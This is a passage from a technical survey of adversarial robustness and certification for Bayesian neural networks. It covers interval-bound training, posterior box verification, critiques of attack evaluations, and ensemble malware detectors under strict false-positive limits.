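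The last layer gives a range of scores for each class. The worst case pairs the lowest score for the true class with the highest score for every other class. If the true class scores between 1.0 and 1.6 and the only other class scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the worst case is 1.0 against 0.8, which gives the true class a probability of 0.55. No allowed attack can push this probability lower, so the input is certified.

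The ranges are often too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how the units depend on each other. If a later neuron subtracts one copy of the fixed-weight neuron's output from an identical copy, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.05 to 0.05. These errors build up from layer to layer. Linear bound propagation reduces them by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input, but requires more computation.

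### From the bound to the posterior

Each network drawn during training has fixed weights, so only the input needs an interval. In variational inference, a training step draws weights from the Gaussian, then computes the probability of the true class on the clean input and a lower bound on that probability under attack. The loss is the negative logarithm of the weighted sum of these two values, plus the usual KL term. Gradients pass through the interval calculation, so the means and spreads of the weights update as before.

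For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Wicker and colleagues replaced the ordinary likelihood with the bounded robust likelihood and left the rest of the sampler unchanged. They started the sampler from a network already trained with ordinary gradient descent.

PGD could supply the worst-case probability instead, but it errs in the opposite direction:

interval bound ≤ true worst-case probability ≤ probability under PGD

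Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the lowest probability an allowed perturbation can give the correct class is 0.45, so a successful attack exists. PGD may only find a perturbation that lowers the probability to 0.60, which makes the input look safe. The interval bound is at most 0.45, so it can't certify the input, but the interval method can also fail to certify inputs that are robust. Training with intervals therefore raises a guaranteed lower bound on the probability, rather than PGD's estimate, which may overstate robustness.

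To certify an averaged prediction, Wicker and colleagues run the interval calculation on each of the N sampled networks. They average the lower bounds for the true class and the upper bounds for every other class. If the true class has the highest average, no allowed attack can change the averaged decision, even if the attacker knows every weight. As in the PAC-Bayes bounds, each network is evaluated under its own worst perturbation, so the certificate is no stronger when the networks are vulnerable to different perturbations.

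The certificate is exact only if the same N networks make every prediction. If new networks are drawn for each prediction, it holds only with a chosen level of confidence. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) proposes to stop drawing once the leading class's lower confidence limit exceeds the upper limit of every other class. This rule applies to a single fixed input and does not cover all the inputs an attacker could change it to.

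### Certified accuracy

Wicker and colleagues tested up to five ways of approximating the posterior on each dataset. The table gives the best certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier provably gets right under every ℓ∞ attack within the budget.

| Dataset | Network | Budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer, 512 units | 0.1 | 75% |
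| FashionMNIST | One hidden layer, 512 units | 0.1 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 1/255 | 50% |

With the standard likelihood, certified accuracy on MNIST was zero. Training against PGD raised accuracy under PGD to around 80%, but certified accuracy stayed at zero. The PGD-trained networks may still have been robust, with ranges too wide to prove it. On FashionMNIST, PGD training did allow some certificates with the tighter linear bounds.

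The network classified only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the 50% with certified predictions make up most of those it gets right. Wicker and colleagues call this certified accuracy comparable to the best results for single networks. The experiments therefore show that interval training works for Bayesian networks, without establishing that using a posterior improves the results.

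They also searched for each image's certified radius, the largest budget at which they could certify it. Interval training roughly doubled the average radius compared with both standard and PGD training. They measured the radius with linear bounds, so the doubling isn't an artefact of using the same bounds for training and testing. But a certified radius is only a lower limit on the true one. Interval training may have made the networks easier to verify as well as harder to attack, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

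The parameter λ sets the balance between clean and worst-case performance. Reducing it from 0.75 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy by about 50 percentage points for one variational method on MNIST.

### Robust networks and robust decisions

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties of a posterior. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from it withstands every allowed attack on an input. Decision robustness holds if no allowed attack changes the decision based on the averaged prediction.

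Neither property settles the other. Take ten equally weighted networks and two classes:

- Each network fails on one perturbation, and no two fail on the same one. A fooled network gives the true class 0.2 while the other nine give it 0.9. The average never falls below 0.83, so the decision is robust, but probabilistic robustness is zero.
- Six networks withstand every attack but are unsure, and one perturbation leaves them at 0.55 while it pushes the other four down to 0.05. Probabilistic robustness is 60%, but the average falls to 0.35 and the decision is wrong.

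Only a probabilistic robustness of 100% guarantees a robust decision. Probabilistic robustness suits a system that draws a single network for each prediction, while decision robustness suits one that averages the predictions of several networks. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) object in *BNN-DP* that probabilistic robustness doesn't directly describe attacks on the network's decision.

### Covering the posterior with boxes

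A Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many networks, so nobody can check them one by one. Wicker and colleagues (2025) check whole regions of weights at once:

1. Draw one set of weights from the posterior and place an interval around each weight. Together, the intervals form a box.
2. Propagate the box of weights and the box of allowed inputs through the network, using the four-corner rule at each multiplication.
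3. If the true class wins even in the worst case, every network in the box is safe. For independent Gaussian weights, the box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its intervals.

The total probability of non-overlapping safe boxes is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The upper bound is 1 minus the probability of boxes in which every network fails.

For decision robustness, they multiply each box's probability by the lowest probability that any network in it gives the true class under attack, and add the results. Networks outside the boxes count as zero. If boxes covering 90% of the posterior guarantee at least 0.7, the averaged probability is at least 0.63, which is above the 0.5 needed to certify a two-class decision. If the boxes cover only 60%, the lower bound falls to 0.42, which is too low to certify the decision.

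With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the approximate posterior is a finite set of networks, so each box shrinks to a single point. Each check covers only a small share of the posterior, so useful bounds require many more draws.

### Why the networks and budgets stay small

The probability of a box shrinks rapidly as the number of weights grows. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the example of a box that extends three standard deviations either side of each weight's mean. It contains more than 99.7% of each weight's distribution, but with 1,000 weights it contains less than 8% of the posterior. Adding more boxes of the same size doesn't help much, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

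Larger boxes cause a different problem, because most of the range they give comes from networks that the posterior would almost never produce. The 512-unit MNIST network has about 407,000 weights, so a single box covering 90% of its posterior must extend just over five standard deviations in every direction. For a unit with 784 equally bright inputs, the box allows all the weights to shift together in the most harmful direction, which has about 140 times the typical effect of independent random shifts.

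A very narrow posterior avoids this, and six of the MNIST networks that Batten and colleagues tested had standard deviations of about 0.00001 per weight. At that width the sampled networks are nearly identical, so the posteriors that are easiest to certify also benefit least from averaging predictions across samples.

Batten and colleagues improved on fixed-size boxes by expanding each box until its safety check failed. Their better version expands the box further in directions where the gradient suggests that the true class will still score highest. The table compares the average probabilistic robustness, in per cent, certified with their boxes and with fixed-size boxes.

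| Network | Budget | Fixed boxes | Expanding boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, one layer of 512 units | 0.025 | 10.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, two layers of 50 units | 0.01 | 58.6 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 units | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 35.6 |

The gains are large for the small networks, but the largest MNIST network still cannot be certified, even at a tiny budget. The CIFAR-10 row lists a budget of zero, so it measures only the effect of varying the weights, and only the last three layers had random weights.

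Batten and colleagues also found an error in the code for the 2020 paper that introduced the box method. For each weight, the code added the boxes' probabilities, then multiplied these sums across the weights. It should have multiplied the weights' probabilities within each box, then added the results. Suppose two boxes each cover a different 10% of the distribution of each weight. With two weights, the correct total is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, but the code gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each further weight doubles the ratio of the code's total to the correct one. The published method was sound, but the 2020 results were much too high.

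The 2025 experiments by Wicker and colleagues show that depth and image size limit the method. With the robust likelihood and a budget of 0.03, bounds for MNIST networks began to fall only when the networks had three wide layers. With the standard likelihood, networks deeper than one layer were hard to certify even at 0.001. On chest X-rays, the method gave useful decision bounds at 128 × 128 pixels, but the bounds fell sharply as resolution increased. For a three-class traffic-sign network with 96% clean accuracy, the guarantees held only up to a budget of about 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step. An earlier preprint under the same title, by Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), certified one speed-limit sign at 2/255 with a two-class network of 471,000 parameters.

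### Avoiding the boxes

Adams and colleagues certify the averaged decision without dividing up the weights. They start at the last layer and work backwards, averaging over one layer's random weights at a time and bounding the result with piecewise linear functions. In the one-neuron example, a weight with mean 0.25 gives an average product between 0.10 and 0.15 before the activation, however widely the weight varies. On FashionMNIST, they report certified lower bounds 93% higher on average than those of an earlier method, at about a thousandth of the computing time. The approach does not provide bounds on probabilistic robustness.

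Another compromise is to accept a small chance of error. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates probabilistic robustness by drawing networks from the posterior and checking each with methods for fixed weights. By a standard inequality, 738 draws are enough to estimate the share that pass to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. Sampling removes the difficulty with random weights, but each check must still cover the attacker's whole input range, so the difficulty with depth remains.

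Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have moved mostly to related problems. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) extends the idea of interval training to variational autoencoders, networks that encode data as random variables and reconstruct it. *BaB-prob* (2025) verifies that the answer of a network with fixed weights stays the same with a required probability under random input noise, which is a weaker threat than an attacker who chooses the noise.

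*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) covers Bayesian networks under attack. Its certificates give a minimum probability that a smoothed prediction stays within chosen regions for every ℓ2 perturbation up to a given size, but they apply to numerical predictions such as vehicle paths, not to classification. Researchers also still use attacks in place of proofs. For example, *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) estimates robustness by applying the one-step fast gradient sign method to 100 sampled networks.

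## Whether averaging over models is a defence by itself

Some researchers have argued that averaging over the posterior is enough to protect a Bayesian network from attacks, without any adversarial training. Two theoretical results support this idea, but only under conditions that real networks don't meet. The best-known experiments supporting it used faulty attacks. When Feng and colleagues fixed the attacks, accuracy on attacked MNIST digits fell to about 2% or less.

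### Two conditions for having no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a two-class Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

1. Its prediction stays the same under every transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways.
2. Its mutual information is above a set threshold everywhere except in small regions around the training examples and their transformed copies.

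The proof also requires the network to fit every training label with probability 1. A prediction counts as confident if one class has a probability above a threshold, for example 0.9. The network's output is continuous, so the prediction stays confident and correct within some distance of each training example. Outside these regions, the mutual information exceeds 0.33 nats, the entropy of the prediction (0.9, 0.1). Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so no class can reach 0.9 there. Every confident prediction is therefore correct.

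The first condition excludes a trivial solution, a network that recognises only its training images and gives uncertain predictions for everything else. Suppose the two classes are two concentric spheres. A network whose predictions don't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others.

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that such a network exists. Their definition of an adversarial example also requires a confident mistake, so an attack that makes the classifier wrong by lowering the true class's probability from 0.95 to 0.15 doesn't count. The theorem therefore addresses whether uncertainty can expose an attack and doesn't guarantee accuracy under attack.

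Gal and Smith tested the idea with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on synthetic images of three digits. A gradient attack with a budget of 0.1 changed the label of 14% of images, barely more than the 10% changed by random noise of the same size. On an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% and the noise 3%. However, the attack sampled only one network per step and relied on momentum to smooth out the resulting noise, so it may have been weak for the reason Zimmermann later found in the tests of Adv-BNN. With Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Smith found "holes" far from the data where the mutual information was close to zero, and used them to make meaningless images that the network classified confidently.

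### Why the gradients might cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, based their argument on gradients instead of uncertainty. Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel patterns. Suppose they form a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than that space, and that a network fits every point on the surface perfectly. The loss is then zero along the surface, so any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to it.

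The data don't determine how a network behaves off the surface they lie on. For any network, Carbone and colleagues construct another that makes the same predictions on the surface but has the opposite gradient off it. Both fit the data equally well, so with a flat prior they have the same posterior probability. They concluded that the gradients average to zero, which would leave a gradient attack with no direction to follow, even though each network is vulnerable by itself.

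The argument has a gap. It shows that an opposite network exists, but cancellation requires networks with opposite gradients to be equally common in the posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier result as a conjecture and prove a version of it for infinitely wide networks. Such a network behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs:

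average prediction at x = Σᵢ aᵢ · K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K depends only on dot products such as x · xᵢ. Moving x in a direction v changes these products in proportion to v · x and v · xᵢ. If all the data lie in a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin) and v is perpendicular to it, both are zero, and so is the slope along v.

Suppose, for example, that every data point has two inputs and lies on the line x₁ = x₂. In any fully connected network, swapping the two input weights of every hidden unit in the first layer doesn't change the predictions on the line, because the inputs are equal there. Independent Gaussian priors of equal width also give both networks the same prior probability. But the swap mirrors the network's function across the line, which reverses the gradient perpendicular to it. The posterior therefore consists of equally probable pairs of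 networks whose gradients perpendicular to the line cancel exactly at the data points.

Bortolussi and colleagues ran an experiment on this line. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient across the line was 0.12 for an ordinary network and between 0.01 and 0.05 for networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, depending on the assumed noise. The gradients of individual sampled networks still varied, as the theory predicts.

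### The premises in real networks

Infinite width may be the least troublesome premise, because the swapping argument works at any width for fully connected networks. But the argument needs the exact posterior. A Gaussian centred on input weights of 3 and 1 will hardly ever produce 1 and 3, so variational inference around a single peak misses most of the mirrored partners, and the average gradient is close to that of the central network. Bortolussi and colleagues expected weaker cancellation from variational inference, and found it in their measurements.

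The flat subspace is a much stronger assumption. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the theorem covers changes to those pixels. Most other pixels vary, and in photographs they all do. If images form a surface, it is curved, and a curved surface can extend in every direction, just as a circle is one-dimensional but doesn't fit inside a straight line. The smallest flat subspace containing the CIFAR-10 photographs is almost certainly the whole input space, in which case the theorem covers no direction. Bortolussi and colleagues reply that a curved surface looks flat close up, so the gradients should roughly cancel if only nearby training points affect a prediction. This is plausible for some kernels, but they don't prove it.

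The networks must also have almost no loss anywhere on the surface, since otherwise the gradient along it remains. In one of Bortolussi and colleagues' main experiments, the networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were 91% accurate on MNIST and 83% on Fashion-MNIST, which is well short of a perfect fit.

### What a zero gradient can hide

Even if every premise held, a zero gradient at the original input would not make the input safe. Suppose that at a distance t off the surface, the averaged probability of the true class is

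0.95 − 50t²

At t = 0 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives an attack that starts there no direction to move in. At t = 0.1 the probability is 0.45, and a two-class classifier is wrong. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. At t = 0.01 the slope is −1, and because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, even a far smaller slope would produce a full-size step outwards. The theorem doesn't cover gradients at these other starting points, so it doesn't support the claim that Bayesian networks are immune to all gradient-based attacks.

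This is the danger of obfuscated gradients, where the attack fails even though the damaging input exists. A black-box attack such as Square can still find that input because it needs only the classifier's outputs. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, could instead follow the gradients of a few fixed networks from the posterior. The theorem allows these gradients to be large.

Carbone and colleagues' own results give reason for caution. They compared gradient attacks with random noise that moves every pixel up or down by the full budget of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

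| Data and inference method | Random noise | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, noise did more damage than PGD. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that vanishing gradients defeat the attacks. But an attack weaker than noise can't be used to measure robustness. In the first row, noise fooled the network on 15% of images, so its accuracy under the worst allowed attack is at most 85%, regardless of the PGD result.

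Bortolussi and colleagues added a black-box test with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the network's output. ZOO was much less effective against Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones. This is some evidence of robustness, but ZOO still depends on slopes, and if the output is numerically flat around an image, the differences are zero, like the gradient.

### Errors in the published attacks

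Feng and colleagues examined the code behind both papers and found three problems. The first is that the attacks averaged the networks' separate gradients, which usually weakens an attack.

The second involves the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. Standard attack software applies softmax to whatever the model outputs, but a Bayesian network already outputs probabilities. Applying softmax again turns a fully confident two-class prediction of (1, 0) into (0.73, 0.27), which distorts the loss and weakens the attack.

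The third is numerical. If the true class leads by a score of 20, its probability is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. This makes the loss and its gradient zero, for a reason unrelated to averaging over a posterior. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, which turns a lead of 20 into 0.2 and a probability of 1 into 0.55. They then tested the attacked images on the original network.

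After these corrections, the MNIST networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 96% on unaltered digits and 2.2% under 40-step PGD. Those trained with variational inference scored 97% and 0.1%. These results are not exactly comparable with the published 97.0% and 93.8%. Carbone and colleagues state a budget of 0.1 and Feng and colleagues' appendix gives 0.3, so part of the fall may come from the larger budget. But in separate tests at a range of smaller budgets, Feng and colleagues found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks.

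Feng and colleagues found similar faults elsewhere. Zhang, Hua and colleagues had proposed a penalty in 2021 to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their code attacked one randomly chosen network and used a PGD step tens of thousands of times larger than the budget. With a corrected attack at a budget of 0.16, accuracy on MNIST fell from 11.4% to 4.2%. The code of Wicker and colleagues (2021) also applied softmax twice and averaged gradients. Feng and colleagues estimate that this raised one of the Fashion-MNIST accuracies under attack from about 6% to 40%. Wicker and colleagues' interval certificates are unaffected because they don't rely on an attack.

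### Four inference methods under attack

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, without adversarial training, using four methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference with independent Gaussian weights, and function-space variational inference, which optimises a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. Each PGD attack took 40 steps, and the final prediction was an average over 100 networks. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after PGD for a four-layer convolutional network on the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

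| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.3 → 6.7 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 → 0.5 | 93.0 → 5.4 | 94.1 → 4.2 |
| Variational inference | 99.2 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 94.8 → 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 93.5 → 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 → 1.1 | 92.3 → 8.0 | 93.5 → 4.7 |

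Every method scored below the 10% expected from guessing, and on two of the datasets the ordinary network did slightly better than all the Bayesian ones. Under a weaker attack, the one-step fast gradient sign method, function-space variational inference scored 44% on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network 24%. This 20-point lead shrank to half a point under PGD, so resisting a weak attack is little evidence of robustness. Feng and colleagues ran no stronger attack because PGD had already succeeded. This is sound, since one successful attack is enough to prove a weakness.

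The results for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are less conclusive about exact posteriors. Feng and colleagues used a network with only about 100,000 weights, ran the sampler on 10,000 training images and kept 100 draws, which took far less computation than Izmailov and colleagues used. They also report two different accuracies on unaltered MNIST digits, 99.3% in the main results and about 96% in an appendix. They leave open whether larger networks sampled in this way would be robust. They dispute that the infinite-width theory explains the published experiments, but not the theory itself. Their finding has earlier support from a 2021 thesis by Blaas, who compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with ordinary training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

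None of the criticised researchers appears to have published a reply. In the journal version of the theory, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) still report that Bayesian networks are more robust, but the journal accepted it in March 2024, before Feng and colleagues' paper appeared. Arce and colleagues have since used one of the attacks from *Attacking Bayes* in their tests.

### Rules for a sound test

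Feng and colleagues turn these failures into seven recommendations:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model, which for these networks is usually one on the averaged prediction.
2. Apply softmax only once.
3. Freeze normalisation layers, which otherwise adjust to each test batch, but leave dropout and other random parts switched on.
4. Watch the gradients during the attack. They should not vanish.
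5. Increase the budget until the model fails. If it doesn't fail, attack a few fixed networks from the posterior.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
7. Attack the whole system, including any uncertainty score it uses to reject inputs.

The fifth rule works because every classifier must fail once the attack budget is large enough. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy well above guessing means the attack is broken.

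### The current standard for a single network

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes both gradient and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the 98 networks listed for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their average accuracy under attack is 53%. The best, a large WideResNet called MeanSparse, scores 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The listed networks date from 2018 to 2024, so a newer, unlisted network may have done better.

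These scores are only upper limits on robustness, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out. *RobustBench* therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack may have overestimated a network's robustness.

A perfect score is probably impossible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where they also studied how robustness grows with network size and training data. They predict that scores will plateau near 90%, and estimate that people would plateau at about the same level, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels.

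At this budget, Bayesian networks without adversarial training score about 5%. IG-BNN, which does train on attacks, would score roughly 55% by interpolation, but against a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The best single networks score about 20 points higher than IG-BNN, but they are much larger and learned from far more images, so the difference doesn't show that a posterior makes a network less robust. IG-BNN outperformed the adversarially trained networks in its own paper, but it no longer outperforms the state of the art.

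## Classifying malware when few false alarms are allowed

A malware detector needs to be judged on its false alarm rate as well as its accuracy under attack, the usual measure for image classifiers. Most files it scans are harmless, so even a small error rate on them can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Averaging several networks helps a good deal when the limit on false alarms is strict, but this was tested without an attacker. Experiments with malware altered to evade detection mostly report how much of it a detector catches, without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

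### Why a 1% error rate is too high

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags, and its true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious files it catches. Suppose a company scans a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malware.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
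| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 900 | 99% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, analysts would have to examine about twelve flagged files to find one that is malicious. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite an estimate that harmless files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. Even at that ratio, a false positive rate of 1.1% would make half of this detector's alarms false. Nguyen and colleagues write that deployed antivirus products need a rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or lower.

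### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A malware detector can score a file by averaging the probability of malware predicted by several networks. Raising the score needed to trigger an alarm (the threshold) lowers both the false positive rate and the detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

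A high AUC can hide poor performance at low false positive rates, because rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a logistic regression model had an AUC of 98.2% and a convolutional network had 97.5%. When the false positive rate was limited to 0.1%, the network caught half of the malware and the logistic regression caught none.

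The threshold also has to be set before the detector is used on new files. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies either chose it on the test set or did not explain how they chose it. Choosing it on the test set relies on information that nobody has in practice, and could change the reported detection rate by more than 30% in relative terms. They set the threshold on validation data, then measured the detection and false positive rates on the test set. As a safety margin, they aimed for 90% of the permitted false positive rate, but some detectors still exceeded the limit.

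### What an ensemble adds

Nguyen and colleagues used two public collections of Windows programs. EMBER2018 has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, half of them malicious, and every test file is newer than the training files. SOREL-20M has about 20 million files, including a test set of 2.8 million harmless and 1.4 million malicious files.

The EMBER2018 experiments used Monte Carlo dropout, with 16 predictions per file, on the logistic regression and on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes. They also included 16 LightGBM models, each a collection of decision trees, trained from different random seeds. The SOREL-20M experiments used five LightGBM models and five ordinary feed-forward networks, again differing only in their seeds. The table gives detection rates in per cent, with the actual false positive rate in brackets where it exceeded the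 limit.

| Dataset and detector | Limit 1% | Limit 0.1% | Limit 0.01% | Limit 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M, feed-forward ensemble | 97.8 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 80.2 |
| SOREL-20M, LightGBM ensemble | 80.6 (1.18) | 52.6 (0.15) | 23.0 | 9.9 |
| EMBER2018, LightGBM ensemble | 88.1 (1.81) | 69.5 (0.16) | 48.9 | not tested |
| EMBER2018, MalConv with dropout | 76.0 (1.18) | 50.0 | 24.2 | not tested |
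| EMBER2018, logistic regression with dropout | 77.8 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

In the best-known result, a single feed-forward network caught an expected 69% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.001%, and an ensemble of five caught 80%. The ensemble raised accuracy only from 98.6% to 98.8%. It weights five ordinary networks equally, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as inspired by Bayesian methods but not explicitly Bayesian.

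The 80% figure is less certain than the dataset's size suggests, because the measured false positive rate of 0.0004% corresponds to just 12 files. Nguyen and colleagues advise distrusting a result when the size of the test set multiplied by the permitted rate is below 100, and here the product is 42. But the ensembles also did better over the whole range of false positive rates up to 0.1%, with an average detection rate of about 93% for the feed-forward ensemble and 90% for a single network.

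Monte Carlo dropout also raised MalConv's average detection rate over the same range, from about 33% to 41%, while overall accuracy improved by less than a percentage point. The results include no ordinary ensemble of MalConv models, so they don't show whether dropout or retraining from new seeds works better.

Nguyen and colleagues also adjusted each file's score using its mutual information and the average entropy of the individual predictions, with weights tuned on validation data. This raised detection only slightly, from 90.2% to 90.9% for the best version with the feed-forward ensemble at the 0.01% limit. The adjustment was more useful for keeping false positives within the limit. With LightGBM on SOREL-20M, it lowered the false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.097%, against a limit of 0.1%, and slightly increased detection. None of these tests included files altered to evade detection.

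### Training on attacked feature vectors

Doan, Yang and colleagues added the attacker in their 2023 malware paper, whose risk bound was discussed earlier. Their detector, Adv-MalBayes, takes as input 2,381 numbers computed from each Windows program. Like IG-BNN, it is trained with Stein variational gradient descent on attacked inputs, but it omits the mutual-information penalty. The attacks change the numbers directly, without producing an altered program. This makes training on a dataset the size of SOREL-20M feasible, because creating working altered programs is slow and hard to automate.

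The table compares Adv-MalBayes with a single adversarially trained network of the same design. It gives each one's accuracy, in per cent, on malware perturbed by PGD attacks at a range of ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset and detector | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M, one network | 95.4 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| SOREL-20M, Adv-MalBayes | 95.5 | 94.2 | 90.5 | 62.9 | 25.4 | 23.1 |
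| EMBER, one network | 86.9 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 64.0 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| EMBER, Adv-MalBayes | 89.2 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 63.1 | 52.6 |

On SOREL-20M, the two detectors are within one percentage point of each other up to a budget of 0.05. At 0.1, Adv-MalBayes detects 62.86% of the malware and the other detector 47.74%, though Adv-MalBayes still misses more than a third. On EMBER, Adv-MalBayes detects more at every budget.

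The size of the lead is uncertain for two reasons. The PGD attack averaged the networks' separate gradients, which usually makes the attack weaker and probably favoured Adv-MalBayes. A second table in the same paper also reports 70.0% for Adv-MalBayes under PGD at a budget of 0.1, 7 points higher than in the first table. That difference is about half the reported lead, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the training run or its settings.

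A single network is also a weak baseline, because Nguyen and colleagues had already shown that five ordinary networks beat one on this dataset. The main results include no ensemble of separately trained networks hardened in the same way, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from Stein variational gradient descent rather than from averaging.

### The missing false positive rate

Doan, Yang and colleagues also report that Bayesian networks raised the detection rate on unaltered files by up to 20 percentage points at low false positive rates. Part of this gain probably comes from averaging alone, because Nguyen and colleagues gained 11 points with five ordinary networks of the same SOREL-20M design.

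The results for attacked malware give accuracy but no false positive rate, so a detector that flagged every file would score 100% at every attack budget. In their formal definition of an attack, Doan, Yang and colleagues count malware as missed when the model gives it a probability below 0.5 of being malware. Doan's thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which contains an earlier version of the work, also defines robustness as accuracy on attacked inputs.

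A strict limit on false alarms may require a threshold far from 0.5. Suppose one harmless file in a thousand scores above 0.9. A detector limited to a false positive rate of 0.1% would need a threshold of 0.9, and an attack that lowered a malicious file's score from 0.99 to 0.7 would succeed. At a threshold of 0.5, the same attack would fail, and the file would count as correctly classified under attack. If the accuracies in the table use a threshold of 0.5, they could be much higher than a detector in practical use would achieve.

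A fair test would set the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, such as 0.1%, on unaltered validation files. It would then alter the malware to evade the classifier at that threshold and report the detection rate. Attackers have no reason to alter harmless files, so the false positive rate would stay the same during the attack.

### From feature vectors to program files

Training on altered feature vectors is useful only if it protects against altered programs, and Doan, Yang and colleagues argue that it must. The detector sees only a program's feature vector. If an attacker edits a malicious program so that it still works and passes as harmless, its vector must therefore fool the detector. So if no allowed vector can fool the detector, no working program can either. The converse is false, because many vectors correspond to no working program.

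The argument holds only if every edit available to the attacker produces a feature vector within the budget. Doan's proof in the thesis assumes this by stating that the limits on programs are at least as strict as the limits on vectors. In the experiments, the budget is a number such as 0.1 applied equally to every feature, and the proof gives no reason why real edits should stay within it.

For example, suppose a malicious program has a value of 0.2 on some feature, and the detector still flags it if that value changes by up to 0.1. If an edit raises the value to 0.7 without breaking the program, this robustness doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag the modified program. Such edits are a realistic concern, since *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that attackers can change almost any feature computed without running the program.

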